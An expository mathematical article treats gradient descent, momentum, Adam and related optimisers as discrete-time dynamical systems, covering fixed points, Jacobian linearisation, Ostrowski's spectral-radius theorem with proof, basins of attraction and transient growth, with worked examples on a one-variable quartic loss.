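# Gradient-based optimisers as discrete-time dynamical systems: fixed points, Jacobian linearisation and local convergence

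## How is an optimiser written as a dynamical system?

A gradient-based optimiser searches for a minimum of a function by taking repeated steps, each computed from the function's slope. Such algorithms train neural networks by adjusting their parameters, the numbers that determine how a network turns inputs into outputs, to reduce a measure of its errors. Gradient descent is the simplest optimiser, and momentum and Adam are well-known refinements of it. All of them apply a rule repeatedly, starting each step from the result of the previous one. A rule that takes the current state of a system to its next state is a discrete-time dynamical system, and there is a developed mathematical theory of where such systems settle and how fast.

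### Loss, gradient and curvature

Let x be the parameters, a list of n real numbers, and let f(x) be the loss, the function to minimise. The gradient ∇f(x) is the list of the n partial derivatives of f, and it points in the direction in which the loss rises fastest. A critical point, where the gradient is zero, is a minimum, a maximum, or a saddle point, from which the loss rises in some directions and falls in others.

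Second derivatives usually distinguish these cases. The Hessian H is the n × n matrix of second derivatives of f. An eigenvalue of H is a number λ for which some nonzero vector e, called an eigenvector, satisfies He = λe, so H only rescales e. At a critical point, each eigenvalue is the curvature of the loss along its eigenvector, so moving a short distance s in that direction changes the loss by about ½λs². For example, the loss ½(x₁² + 10x₂²) has gradient (x₁, 10x₂) and a diagonal Hessian with entries 1 and 10, which are the curvatures at the minimum. The largest curvature, here 10, is called the sharpness and written λmax.

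A loss of a single variable is enough to show most of what follows. Hofmann (2026), in *The Map Behind the Flow*, builds a theory of training from

f(x) = ¼(x² − 1)².

Its derivative, x³ − x, is zero at −1, 0 and 1. Its second derivative, 3x² − 1, equals 2 at −1 and 1, which are the two minima, and −1 at 0, which is a local maximum.

### Gradient descent as a map

Gradient descent moves against the gradient by an amount that a positive number η, the step size or learning rate, controls:

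x(t+1) = x(t) − η∇f(x(t)).

When the step size η and the objective f are fixed, the gradient descent update depends only on x(t). It can therefore be written as x(t+1) = T(x(t)), where T(x) = x − η∇f(x) is the update map. Training applies T repeatedly, and the resulting sequence x(0), x(1), x(2), … is called an orbit.

Gradient descent on Hofmann's loss with η = 0.2, started at x(0) = 2, first moves to 2 − 0.2 × 6 = 0.8, because the derivative at 2 is 2³ − 2 = 6. The next four iterates are 0.858, 0.903, 0.936 and 0.959, which approach the minimum at 1. The distances from 1 after these five steps are 0.200, 0.142, 0.097, 0.064 and 0.041. The ratio of each distance to the previous one is 0.71, then 0.68, 0.66 and 0.64, and it continues to fall towards 0.6.

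At x = 1 the derivative is zero and T(1) = 1. A point x with T(x) = x is called a fixed point of the map.

Iterating a map to reach its fixed point is much older than machine learning. Numerical analysts call it successive approximation, and Saad, in *Acceleration methods for fixed point iterations*, describes it as the form that early methods for solving systems of equations often took. Gander, Henry and Wanner, in *Landmarks in the History of Iterative Methods*, trace it through Indian and Arabic mathematics. One of their examples is the astronomer al-Kāshī (c. 1380–1429), who needed sin 1° for his tables. He knew sin 3° and in essence iterated the map that takes x to (sin 3°)/3 + (4/3)x³, which cuts the error by a factor of about 800 at each step near the solution. Gradient descent follows the same procedure with a different map, and usually converges much more slowly.

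### Optimisers with memory need a larger state

Momentum adds a velocity v to gradient descent. Lecture slides from the University of Toronto give the update, in the present notation, as

v(t+1) = βv(t) − η∇f(x(t)), x(t+1) = x(t) + v(t+1),

where β, a number between 0 and 1, sets how much of the old velocity survives.

This rule is not a map on x. Put the parameter at the minimum x = 1 of the loss above, with β = 0.9. If the velocity is 0, the next value of x is 1. If the velocity is −0.5, the gradient is still zero but the next value is 1 − 0.45 = 0.55. No function of x alone can return both 1 and 0.55 for the input 1. The rule is, however, a perfectly good map on pairs:

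T(x, v) = (x + βv − η∇f(x), βv − η∇f(x)).

The pair (x, v) is the state, meaning everything the optimiser carries from one step to the next. For plain gradient descent the state is just x.

There is some freedom in choosing the state. Since v(t) = x(t) − x(t−1), one can remove the velocity and write the same method with two successive positions:

x(t+1) = x(t) + β(x(t) − x(t−1)) − η∇f(x(t)).

Davenport and Romberg (2026), in lecture notes at Georgia Tech, derive this form from the motion of a body with mass, which explains its usual name, the heavy-ball method. It comes from the Soviet mathematician Boris Polyak. In *Some methods of speeding up the convergence of iteration methods*, Polyak (1964) classes it as a k-step method, meaning one that computes the next iterate from the previous k. Successive approximation is the one-step case. It is simple to compute but often very slow, and Polyak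 wanted to speed it up with little extra computation. He also notes that minimising a differentiable function comes down to solving the equation gradient = 0, so the theory of iteration applies to optimisation. Any k-step method becomes a one-step method if the state holds the last k iterates.

Adam, one of the most used optimisers for neural networks, keeps track of the parameters x, a running average m of past gradients, and a running average s of their entrywise squares. (Most authors write v for s, but here v is already used for momentum.) Bock and Weiß (2021), in *Local Convergence of Adaptive Gradient Descent Optimizers*, analyse Adam as an iteration on this state of 3n numbers.

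### The Jacobian, its eigenvalues and the spectral radius

A fixed point is attracting if every orbit that starts close enough to it stays close and converges to it. On Hofmann's loss with η = 0.2, the point 1 is attracting. The point 0 is also fixed, but an orbit that starts at 0.01 moves to 0.012 and continues towards 1, so 0 is not attracting.

The two fixed points differ in the derivative of the update map, T′(x) = 1 − η(3x² − 1), which is 0.6 at x = 1 and 1.2 at x = 0. At each step, a small error near 1 shrinks to about 0.6 of its size, the value the ratios above were approaching, while a small error near 0 grows by about a fifth.

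When the state contains several numbers, the derivative becomes a matrix. The Jacobian J of a map T is the matrix of its first partial derivatives, and its entry in row i and column j is the rate at which the i-th output changes with the j-th input. With J evaluated at a fixed point x*, T(x* + e) is x* + Je plus terms much smaller than e when e is small, so one step turns a small error e into roughly Je. *On the Convergence of Gradient Descent for Large Learning Rates* (2024) refers to this matrix when it discusses linearising a map at a point.

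The eigenvalues of J at a fixed point are its multipliers, and the largest of their absolute values is the spectral radius ρ(J). For momentum on the same loss, with η = 0.2 and β = 0.9, the Jacobian at (x, v) = (1, 0) has rows (0.6, 0.9) and (−0.4, 0.9). Its multipliers are the complex numbers 0.75 ± 0.58i, both of absolute value √0.9, so ρ(J) ≈ 0.95. A complex pair means that the error turns as it shrinks, and the orbit spirals into the fixed point. (That is slower than the 0.6 of plain gradient descent. Momentum earns its keep when a loss has curvatures of very different sizes, and a loss of one variable has only one.)

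The spectral radius describes long-run convergence, but a single step can still move away from the fixed point. *How Many Steps Still Left to x∗?* (Cătinaş, 2021) gives the linear map that takes (a, b) to (2b, a/8), whose eigenvalues are ½ and −½. Its orbit from (0, 1) goes to (2, 0), (0, 0.25), (0.5, 0) and (0, 0.0625). The steps alternately double the distance from the fixed point at the origin and divide it by eight, so on average the distance halves with each step. The definition of "attracting" therefore has to require that orbits stay close, rather than that each step reduce the distance.

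The general theorem that a fixed point is attracting whenever ρ(J) < 1 is named after Alexander Ostrowski. According to Cătinaş, Ernst Schröder had the one-variable case in 1870, Oskar Perron essentially had the eigenvalue version in 1929, and Ostrowski gave the standard formulation in 1957. For the theorem, later authors cite James Ortega and Werner Rheinboldt's textbook *Iterative Solution of Nonlinear Equations in Several Variables* (1970).

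### When the map changes from step to step

So far T has been the same function at every step, which makes the system autonomous. Much practical training is not autonomous, because engineers lower the step size on a schedule, so each step has its own map T_t(x) = x − η_t∇f(x). Farid (2026), in *Large Language Models as Nonlinear Dynamical Systems*, lists two more things that change during training: the data, and the preconditioner, a matrix that rescales the gradient in methods like Adam. If the optimiser estimates the gradient from a random batch of examples, the map is also random.

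A critical point stays fixed under any step-size schedule η_t, since a zero gradient gives a zero step. But orbits that start nearby may not converge to it, even if it is an attracting fixed point of the map at every step. For example, let f(x) = ½x², whose gradient is x, and let the step sizes be 1/4, 1/9, 1/16 and so on. Each map has 0 as an attracting fixed point, with a multiplier between 0 and 1. But the step sizes shrink so fast that the orbit from x(0) = 1 runs 0.75, 0.667, 0.625, … and converges to ½, where the gradient is not zero.

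In several dimensions, the iterates can diverge even when all eigenvalues are zero at every step. The maps that take (a, b) to (2b, 0) and to (0, 2a) both have only zero eigenvalues, and either one alone sends every starting point to the origin within two steps. Alternating them from (0, 1) gives (2, 0), (0, 4), (8, 0), (0, 16), and so on. Bock and Weiß make the general point that keeping the spectral radius at every step below some constant less than one does not guarantee convergence.

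Putting the step number into the state, so that (t, x) goes to (t + 1, T_t(x)), restores a single map, but this map has no fixed points because t always increases. The difficulty is milder for Adam, whose standard algorithm multiplies the step by a bias correction that depends on t but tends to 1. Bock and Weiß therefore study the autonomous map without the correction and treat the correction as a disturbance that dies away.

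### Near a minimum, and everywhere else

Except in borderline cases, the multipliers at a minimum determine its local behaviour, meaning whether an orbit that starts nearby converges to it and at what rate. They don't settle the global question of where an orbit from an arbitrary start ends up. Cătinaş (2009), in *Estimating the radius of an attraction ball*, observes that Ostrowski's theorem doesn't specify how close the starting point must be for convergence.

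The set of all starts whose orbits converge to a given fixed point is its basin of attraction. Hofmann's loss has a surprisingly intricate set of basins for a function that fits on one line. These are the first steps from six starts, all with η = 0.2:

| x(0) | x(1) | x(2) | x(3) | Where the orbit ends |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.8 | 0.858 | 0.903 | 1 |
| √6 ≈ 2.449 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0, the local maximum |
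| 3 | −1.8 | −0.994 | −0.996 | −1 |
| 3.2 | −2.714 | 0.740 | 0.807 | 1 |
| √11 ≈ 3.317 | −3.317 | 3.317 | −3.317 | nowhere: it alternates for ever |
| 3.5 | −4.375 | 11.5 | −290 | nowhere: it diverges |

Hofmann shows that for any η between 0 and 1, the two minima together attract the starts with 0 < |x| < √(1 + 2/η), a bound of √11 when η = 0.2. There is a small exception, visible in the second row. A start at exactly √(1 + 1/η) lands on the local maximum and stays there, as does a countable set of other starts that reach that value later. In practice, rounding error would move nearly all of them off the maximum.

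Inside that range, the sign of the starting point does not determine which minimum the orbit converges to. Starting points between 0 and 2.449 converge to 1. Those from 2.449 to about 3.145 overshoot 0 and converge to −1, and those from 3.145 to about 3.285 cross 0 twice and converge to 1. The intervals continue to alternate and get narrower as they approach √11. They cannot be determined from the multiplier, which is 0.6 at both minima.

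This effect is also absent from the gradient flow dx/dt = −∇f(x), the most common simplification of gradient descent. Orbits stay close to this smooth motion when η is very small. Starting from x = 3, the flow moves down to 1 and stops because it cannot jump across the local maximum. The map with η = 0.2 jumps across it and ends at −1. Hofmann argues for studying the map directly because effects like this disappear in the small-step limit.

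In *Gradient Descent with Large Step Sizes*, Liang and Montúfar (2025) study the loss ½(uv − y)², where u and v are parameters and y is a target number, and a generalisation in which u and v are vectors. They prove that whenever η|y| < 1, the starting points from which gradient descent converges to a minimum fill a bounded region with a smooth boundary, up to a set of zero area. For y = 1, the minima form the curve uv = 1, and on the diagonal u = v gradient descent reduces to the one-variable map above. For y = 1 and η = 0.2, the boundary crosses the diagonal at u = v = √11, in agreement with Hofmann.

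In this problem, we can therefore predict whether an orbit converges, but not where. Every neighbourhood of a boundary point contains starting points that lead to minima arbitrarily far out along the curve, and others that lead to the saddle point at (0, 0). When Liang and Montúfar add a penalty on large parameters, the boundary becomes fractal, and even convergence becomes hard to predict near it.

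Bock and Weiß conclude that a local convergence theorem is the most one can hope for with Adam. They base this on an earlier result that, for any choice of hyperparameters, there are simple quadratic losses on which Adam has an orbit that alternates between two states and never converges.

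## Which points does the update leave unchanged?

Gradient descent leaves x unchanged when x − η∇f(x) = x. Since η is not zero, this happens exactly when ∇f(x) = 0. The fixed points of gradient descent are therefore the critical points of the loss for every nonzero step size. Lee, Simchowitz and colleagues (2016), in *Gradient Descent Converges to Minimizers*, include this equivalence in their definition of a critical point and then study the loss through the fixed points of the update map.

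Gradient descent leaves a point unchanged exactly when the gradient there is zero, whether the point is a minimum, a maximum or a saddle. Lee and colleagues use the loss ½x₁² + ¼x₂⁴ − ½x₂², for which gradient descent takes (x₁, x₂) to ((1 − η)x₁, (1 + η)x₂ − ηx₂³). This update has three fixed points: minima at (0, 1) and (0, −1), and a saddle at (0, 0). For a small step size, an orbit that starts on the line x₂ = 0 converges to the saddle, but a randomly chosen starting point has probability zero of doing so.

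A minimum can be a fixed point and still repel nearby orbits. On Hofmann's loss ¼(x² − 1)², the point 1 is fixed for both η = 0.2 and η = 1.5. But with η = 1.5, an orbit starting at 1.01 moves in one step to about 0.98, about twice as far from the minimum.

### Where a convergent orbit can end

If T is continuous and the orbit x(0), x(1), x(2), … converges to x*, then x* is a fixed point of T. By continuity, T(x(t)) converges to T(x*). But T(x(t)) is x(t+1), so this is the same orbit shifted by one place, and it also converges to x*. A sequence has only one limit, so T(x*) = x*.

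For a loss with a continuous gradient, the limit of every convergent orbit of gradient descent is therefore a critical point. The theorem does not guarantee that an orbit converges, and on Hofmann's loss some orbits alternate forever or diverge.

### Momentum, Adam and preconditioners

A momentum step adds the new velocity, βv − η∇f(x), to x. If x stays the same, the new velocity is zero. If v also stays the same, the old velocity was zero too, which leaves η∇f(x) = 0. So the fixed states are the pairs (x, 0) in which x is a critical point.

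Adam, without its bias correction, updates its two averages and then the parameters:

m ← β₁m + (1 − β₁)∇f(x)

s ← β₂s + (1 − β₂)∇f(x)²

x ← x − ηm/(√s + ε)

Here β₁ and β₂ are numbers between 0 and 1 that set how slowly past values decay in the averages, ε is a small positive constant, and the squares, roots and divisions act on each coordinate separately. The first line leaves m unchanged only if m = ∇f(x), the second leaves s unchanged only if s = ∇f(x)², and the third leaves x unchanged only if m = 0. A fixed point must therefore have ∇f(x) = 0, m = 0 and s = 0. Bock and Weiß prove as a lemma that a state with both averages at zero is fixed exactly when the gradient is zero.

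The lemma also covers Adam with bias correction, where the map changes from step to step and a state is called fixed if every map leaves it unchanged. States that are fixed without the correction stay fixed, because the correction only multiplies a step that is already zero. The constant ε is needed because without it the update at a fixed state would be 0/0.

The same reasoning applies to any method of the form T(x) = x − ηP(x)∇f(x), where P(x) is a preconditioner. If P(x) is invertible, it sends only the zero vector to zero, so the fixed points are again the critical points. A preconditioner that is not invertible can add fixed points. For example, if f has two variables and P sets the second coordinate of the gradient to zero, every point where the first partial derivative is zero is fixed.

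An invertible preconditioner can still change which fixed points attract. Newton's method preconditions with the inverse Hessian and sets η = 1, so on Hofmann's loss it takes x to 2x³/(3x² − 1). Starting from 0.1, it moves to about −0.002 and then to about 0.00000002, converging very quickly to the local maximum at 0, which repels gradient descent.

### Weight decay moves the fixed points

Engineers often add weight decay, which pulls every parameter towards zero at each step. With decay strength d, gradient descent becomes x ← x − η(∇f(x) + dx). Its fixed points satisfy ∇f(x) = −dx, so a critical point of f stays fixed only if it is the origin. Chen, Li and colleagues (2025) point out in *Cautious Weight Decay* that the method is exactly gradient descent on f(x) + (d/2)‖x‖², where ‖x‖² is the sum of the squared parameters. Its fixed points are therefore the critical points of this function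 instead of f.

AdamW is Adam with the decay applied directly to the parameters, outside the averages:

x ← x − η(m/(√s + ε) + dx)

At a fixed state the averages again satisfy m = ∇f(x) and s = ∇f(x)². Write g for one coordinate of the gradient and x for the same coordinate of the parameters. Then √s = |g|, and the last line requires

g/(|g| + ε) = −dx.

So g and x have opposite signs, or both are zero. Taking absolute values gives |g| = d|x|(|g| + ε), and solving for |g| gives

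|g| = εd|x| / (1 − d|x|).

The fraction |g|/(|g| + ε) is always less than 1, so every fixed point has d|x| < 1 in each coordinate. The fixed points lie inside a box that extends 1/d on either side of zero. (Bock and Weiß use √(s + ε²) in place of √s + ε. The box is then the same, but the gradient has size εd|x|/√(1 − d²x²).)

Hofmann's loss shows how different the two kinds of decay are. The table gives the positive fixed point and the derivative of f there, with ε = 10⁻⁸ for AdamW.

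| d | Gradient descent with decay | Derivative there | AdamW | Derivative there |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.949 | −0.095 | 1 − 6 × 10⁻¹⁰ | −1.1 × 10⁻⁹ |
| 0.5 | 0.707 | −0.354 | 1 − 5 × 10⁻⁹ | −10⁻⁸ |
| 2 | none | – | 0.5 − 1.3 × 10⁻⁸ | −0.375 |

When the minimum at 1 is well inside the box, AdamW's fixed point is very close to it. With d = 2 the box ends at 0.5, so the minimum is outside it, and the fixed point is just below 0.5, where the loss is still falling steeply.

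This agrees with a theorem in Xie and Li's *Implicit Bias of AdamW* (2024) about AdamW without ε and with exact gradients. The theorem assumes that β₁ ≤ β₂ and that the step sizes never increase but have an infinite sum. If the parameters converge, the limit satisfies the first-order conditions for minimising f subject to |x| ≤ 1/d in every coordinate. The partial derivative is zero in each coordinate where |x| < 1/d, and where |x| = 1/d the loss may still decrease as |x| grows. Chen and colleagues apply a similar fixed-point argument to the newer optimisers Lion and Muon. For Lion it gives the same constraint, and for Muon it gives a bound of 1/d on the largest singular value of a weight matrix.

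With ε > 0, the AdamW fixed points are the critical points of a modified loss. Integrating the formula for |g| shows that the added term is ε(−|x| − ln(1 − d|x|)/d) for each coordinate, which is tiny near x = 0 and grows without limit as |x| approaches 1/d. According to *On the Convergence of Continuous-Time AdamW* (Wang and Ning, 2026), Su, Chen and Liu (2026) identified such an objective but also found that a strict local minimum of it can be an unstable fixed point.

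The near-match in the table depends on exact gradients. Wang and Ning allow for noise from random batches in the continuous motion that AdamW approaches as its step size shrinks and its averages lengthen to match. In each coordinate, this motion rests where g + d(ε + √S)x = 0, where S is the mean squared batch gradient. Noise keeps S above zero even at a minimum, so √S can be far larger than ε. If √S is 1 near the minimum of Hofmann's loss and d = 0.1, the rest point is about 0.949, the same as for gradient descent with decay. The shift is larger at flat minima. For one family of polynomial losses with a minimum at 1, indexed by an exponent p, Wang and Ning find that the rest point lies about (2d)^(1/(p−1)) below the minimum. For p = 4, a decay of only 0.001 shifts it by about 0.13.

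### Discontinuous updates

Sign descent moves each parameter by η against the sign of its partial derivative, whatever the derivative's size. Xie and Li treat AdamW as a smoothed version of it. If the sign of zero counts as zero, the fixed points of sign descent are the critical points, as before. But the map is discontinuous at a minimum, which stays fixed while points arbitrarily close to it move by a full η. On ½x² with η = 0.2, the orbit from 0.5 goes to 0.3 and 0.1, then alternates between −0.1 and 0.1 forever. The orbit from 0.4 reaches 0 only because it lands there exactly.

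Adding decay to sign descent means that its fixed points no longer match the critical points. At a critical point x other than the origin, the sign term vanishes, but the decay still moves x to (1 − ηd)x. Such a point can still be a limit if the step sizes shrink to zero. Near a minimum at x = 1 with d = 0.1, the signs must average −0.1 to cancel the decay, so the derivative must be negative on 55% of the steps and positive on 45%, weighted by step size. Xie and Li's proof handles the jump in the sign function by following a weighted average of past directions, which converges even though the individual directions need not.

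An orbit can also converge to a point that its map does not fix. Chen and colleagues propose a cautious decay that, for gradient descent, acts only on coordinates where the parameter and its partial derivative have the same sign, or where the derivative is zero. On Hofmann's loss with η = 0.2, an orbit of this method starting at 0.8 approaches 1 exactly as ordinary gradient descent does, because the derivative is negative between 0 and 1 and the decay stays off. At 1 the derivative is zero, so the decay switches on and the map moves 1 to 1 − 0.2d. The limit is a minimum but not a fixed point, which the theorem above would rule out if the map were continuous.

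### Step sizes that run out

The theorem concerns a single map, so it does not cover the orbit on ½x² that converged to ½ under the step sizes 1/4, 1/9, 1/16 and so on. That orbit uses a different map at each step, and these maps approach the identity. The identity fixes every point, so knowing that the limit is one of its fixed points does not help locate it.

Whether a convergent orbit must end at a critical point depends on the sum of the step sizes. Suppose the sum is infinite and the orbit converges to a point where the gradient is some g ≠ 0. Once the orbit is close enough to that point, every gradient is nearly g, so each step moves the orbit by about η_t‖g‖ in nearly the direction −g. These steps add up to an infinite displacement, which is impossible for a convergent orbit, so the limit must be a critical point.

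If the step sizes have a finite sum and the gradient never exceeds G in length, the orbit can travel at most G times that sum. For example, if the gradient is at most 1 in length and the step sizes add up to π²/6 − 1 ≈ 0.645, an orbit starting at 1 can't reach a minimum at 0. The distance between successive iterates is η_t‖∇f(x_t)‖, which can be small simply because η_t is small, so on its own it is a poor test of convergence to a critical point.

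### Random batches

Stochastic gradient descent replaces ∇f with the average gradient over a random batch of training examples. Each batch gives its own map, and a point is fixed under all of them only if every batch gradient is zero there. For example, suppose two training examples have losses ½(x − 1)² and ½(x + 1)², and each step uses one of them. The average loss has its minimum at x = 0, but the two gradients there are −1 and 1, so the next step moves x to η or −η.

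If a batch can be any set of b examples out of N, with b < N, the condition holds exactly when every example's gradient is zero. When two batches differ only in that one contains example i where the other contains example j, their gradients differ by (g_i − g_j)/b, where g_i is the gradient of example i alone. If both batch gradients are zero, then g_i = g_j. All the example gradients are therefore equal, and since their average over a batch is zero, each of them is zero.

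A minimum with this property is called interpolating. *Exact Mean Square Linear Stability Analysis for SGD* (2023) also requires that no example's Hessian have a negative eigenvalue. *A Dynamical Systems Perspective on the Analysis of Neural Networks* (2025) notes that global minima are not necessarily fixed points of stochastic gradient descent, but interpolating parameters are fixed for every batch. If a network fits every training example exactly under squared error, each example's loss is zero, its lowest possible value, so each gradient vanishes. Networks with many more parameters than they need can often fit the data exactly. With cross-entropy, the usual loss for classification, an example's loss only approaches zero as the network's confidence grows without limit, so exact interpolation is impossible at finite parameters.

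### Pairs of points that trade places

An orbit of period two alternates between two different points x and y, with y = x − η∇f(x) and x = y − η∇f(y). Both are fixed points of the map that takes two steps. Adding the equations gives ∇f(x) = −∇f(y), and neither gradient is zero, since otherwise x and y would be equal. On Hofmann's loss with η = 0.2, the fixed points of the two-step map are the critical points −1, 0 and 1 and the pair ±√11, where the derivative is about ±33.

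Litman (2026), in *The Origin of Edge of Stability*, obtains both kinds of point from a single function of two variables,

f(x) + f(y) − ‖x − y‖²/(2η).

The critical points of f(x) + f(y) − ‖x − y‖²/(2η) are the pairs that satisfy both y = x − η∇f(x) and x = y − η∇f(y). These are the fixed points of gradient descent, where x = y, and its period-two orbits, where x ≠ y. Litman also shows that gradient descent returns to its starting point after two steps exactly when the Hessian, averaged along the segment between the two points, multiplies the step by 2/η. For the loss x⁴/4 − x²/2 with η = 0.2, the points ±√11 form such an orbit, because the average of 3x² − 1 between them is 11 − 1 = 10, which equals 2/0.2. Some period-two orbits branch off from a minimum as the step size grows, but this one exists at a step size where both minima are attracting. Recording only every second iterate of this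 orbit would give a constant sequence, which would look converged even though the loss is steep at that point.

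## Why does the spectral radius of the Jacobian decide local convergence?

Near a fixed point x* of the optimiser's update map T, one step turns a small error e into roughly Je, where J is the Jacobian of T at x*. If this were exact, the error after t steps would be Jᵗe, and Jᵗ tends to zero exactly when every eigenvalue of J has absolute value below one, i.e. when ρ(J) < 1. Ostrowski's theorem shows that this condition is also sufficient for x* to be attracting under T itself, provided that x* is in the interior of T's domain and T is differentiable there.

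Here x stands for the whole state. The theorem requires T to be defined on some small ball around x*, but T needs a derivative only at x*. The theorem also holds in infinite-dimensional spaces. *Inverse Iterations for Phase-Invariant Nonlinear Eigenvalue Problems* (2026) applies it to an algorithm whose state is a function instead of a list of numbers.

### The proof

Since T is differentiable at x* and T(x*) = x*, the error after one step is

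T(x* + e) − x* = Je + h(e),

where the remainder h(e) becomes negligible relative to e as e shrinks: ‖h(e)‖/‖e‖ tends to 0.

As the map that takes (a, b) to (2b, a/8) showed, J need not shorten every error even when ρ(J) < 1. The matrix J with 0.9 on the diagonal and 10 above it, which sends (a, b) to (0.9a + 10b, 0.9b), is another example. Both multipliers are 0.9, yet J sends (0, 1) to (10, 0.9). J does shorten every error if we measure length differently. A norm is a rule that assigns lengths to vectors, and the norm ‖J‖ of a matrix is the largest factor by which it stretches any vector under that rule. Suppose the length of (a, b) is N = max(|a|, 200|b|). Then |0.9a + 10b| is at most 0.9N + 0.05N, and 200 × 0.9|b| is at most 0.9N, so J shortens every vector by at least 5% and ‖J‖ = 0.95. Replacing 200 with 1000 lowers ‖J‖ to 0.91, and a large enough weight brings it as close to 0.9 as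 one likes.

The same trick works for any J. A rotation of the coordinates, possibly a complex one, makes J upper triangular with the multipliers on its diagonal. Multiplying the k-th coordinate by θᵏ⁻¹, for some large θ, then leaves the diagonal unchanged and divides the entry in row i and column j, for j > i, by θʲ⁻ⁱ. For any δ > 0, a large enough θ makes the entries above the diagonal so small that the norm of J in the new coordinates is at most ρ(J) + δ. *MATH36001*, lecture notes from the University of Manchester, uses this scaling to prove that Jᵗ tends to zero exactly when ρ(J) < 1.

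The remainder is now easy to absorb. Pick a number q between ρ(J) and 1, and a norm in which ‖J‖ is at most halfway from ρ(J) to q. Because h(e) is negligible for small e, there is a radius r such that ‖h(e)‖ ≤ ½(q − ρ(J))‖e‖ whenever ‖e‖ < r. Adding the two bounds gives

‖T(x* + e) − x*‖ ≤ q‖e‖ whenever ‖e‖ < r.

An orbit that starts inside this ball is still inside it after one step, so the same bound applies to the next step, and by induction ‖e(t)‖ ≤ qᵗ‖e(0)‖ for every t.

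Any two norms on a finite-dimensional space agree up to constant factors, so the error satisfies ‖e(t)‖ ≤ Cqᵗ‖e(0)‖ in the Euclidean norm, where C does not depend on the starting point. Orbits that start close enough to x* therefore stay close and converge to it, so x* is attracting.

There is a second proof that builds the right way of measuring from the dynamics. Bof, Carli and Schenato (2018), in *Lyapunov Theory for Discrete Time Systems*, use a Lyapunov function, a positive quantity that falls at every step. A suitable one is

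V(e) = ‖e‖² + ‖Je‖² + ‖J²e‖² + …,

the total of the squared errors that the linear map would produce from e onwards. The sum is finite when ρ(J) < 1. One linear step removes the first term, so V falls by exactly ‖e‖², and near x* the remainder is too small to cancel that drop. For the matrix above, √V is about 2.3 at (1, 0) and about 162 at (0, 1). The second error has the same ordinary length as the first but causes far more trouble later.

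### How fast the error shrinks

The proof works for every q above ρ(J), so the error eventually falls at least as fast as qᵗ for each such q. According to *A Closed-Form Bound on the Asymptotic Linear Convergence of Iterative Methods* (Vu and Raich, 2021), Polyak proved a bound of this form in the 1964 paper on speeding up iterations. *On the Superlinear Convergence of the Successive Approximations Method* (Cătinaş, 2002) restates the sharp version from Ortega and Rheinboldt's textbook. For an orbit that converges to x*, the average factor by which the error shrinks per step in the long run is lim sup ‖x(t) − x*‖^(1/t). The largest such factor among all orbits that converge to x* is exactly ρ(J).

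Some orbits converge faster than the spectral radius suggests. Gradient descent on ½(x₁² + 10x₂²) with η = 0.1 has multipliers 0.9 and 0. A start with x₁ = 0 reaches the minimum in one step, while every other start approaches it with factor 0.9. An orbit can converge faster than every geometric rate only if some multiplier is zero, because otherwise J is invertible and can't shrink an error by more than some fixed factor per step.

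On a quadratic loss, the gradient descent map is affine, so the remainder h(e) is zero and the ball can be any size. Gradient descent then converges from every starting point to the same minimum if and only if ρ(J) < 1.

### Why a fixed norm will not do

For any induced norm, ρ(J) ≤ ‖J‖, because J stretches the eigenvector of its largest eigenvalue (in absolute value) by ρ(J). A norm below one is therefore enough for local convergence. *Nonlinear equations*, a set of lecture notes from the University of Maryland, begins with this easier theorem and then replaces the norm with ρ. But requiring ‖J‖ < 1 in a norm fixed in advance rules out many attracting fixed points. For example, the matrix with rows (0.9, 10) and (0, 0.9) has spectral radius 0.9, but its Euclidean norm is about 10.1.

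Whether an orbit converges does not depend on the coordinates used to describe the state, so a test that decides convergence can't depend on them either. If x = Sy for an invertible matrix S, the Jacobian in the y coordinates is S⁻¹JS. This matrix has the same eigenvalues as J, and therefore the same spectral radius ρ(J), but its norm can be almost any value that is at least ρ(J).

A fixed norm does measure something real, though, which is how far an error can grow before it decays. The powers of the example matrix have 0.9ᵗ on the diagonal and 10t × 0.9ᵗ⁻¹ above it. Starting from the error (0, 1), the lengths are:

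| Step | 0 | 1 | 2 | 5 | 10 | 20 | 50 | 63 | 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Length of the error | 1 | 10.0 | 18.0 | 32.8 | 38.7 | 27.0 | 2.9 | 0.92 | 0.030 |

An error of 1 grows to about 39 near step 10 and falls below its initial size only at step 63, a pattern called transient growth. The bound needs q slightly above ρ(J) because the factor t makes the error divided by 0.9ᵗ grow without limit, so no constant C would work with q = 0.9. The t-th root of ‖Jᵗ‖ tends to ρ(J) in any norm, but slowly. Here it is 1.44 at t = 10, 0.965 at t = 100 and 0.908 at t = 1000.

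Plain gradient descent does not have this problem near a minimum, because its Jacobian I − ηH is symmetric, and the norm of a symmetric matrix in ordinary length equals its spectral radius. Momentum's Jacobian is not symmetric, so the error can grow before it shrinks. Mohammadi, Samuelson and Jovanović (2021), in *Transient growth of accelerated optimization algorithms*, study this growth on quadratic losses for the heavy-ball method and Nesterov's method, which evaluates the gradient at a point slightly ahead of the current one. With the step size and momentum that give the best asymptotic rate, both the peak of the worst-case error and the number of steps to reach it are proportional to √κ, where κ is the condition number, the largest curvature divided by the smallest.

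For κ = 1000, the heavy-ball method tuned to minimise ρ(J) has a spectral radius of about 0.939. But if it starts at rest at distance 1 from the minimum along the steepest direction, its distance grows to a peak of 11.6 after 15 steps. Nesterov's method, started at rest, never moves further from the minimum than its starting point. In a run of only a few dozen steps, the heavy-ball peak matters more than ρ(J).

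### When a multiplier has absolute value above one

The theorem has a partial converse. If at least one multiplier lies outside the unit circle (has absolute value greater than one), then x* is unstable, meaning that some orbits leave a fixed neighbourhood of x* however close to it they start. *Discrete Counter Part of Proposition 6.2.1* (2025), a note from Ohio State University, proves this by splitting the error into u, the coordinates that belong to multipliers outside the unit circle, and w, the remaining coordinates. Let μ > 1 be a lower bound on the absolute values of the multipliers corresponding to u.

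With coordinates scaled as before, one linear step multiplies |u| by at least μ − ε and |w| by at most 1 + ε. Close to x* the remainder adds at most ε(|u| + |w|) to either part. Subtracting the two estimates shows that after one step |u| − |w| is at least

(μ − 3ε)|u| − (1 + 3ε)|w|.

If ε < (μ − 1)/6, then μ − 3ε > 1 + 3ε, so |u| − |w| grows by a factor of at least 1 + 3ε at each step. An orbit that starts with |u| > |w|, however small both are, therefore eventually leaves the neighbourhood where the estimates hold.

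The converse is partial because it concerns only some nearby orbits. If other multipliers lie inside the unit circle, some starting points near x* can still converge to it, as those on the line x₂ = 0 do in Lee and colleagues' saddle example.

### The boundary, where the linear part cannot decide

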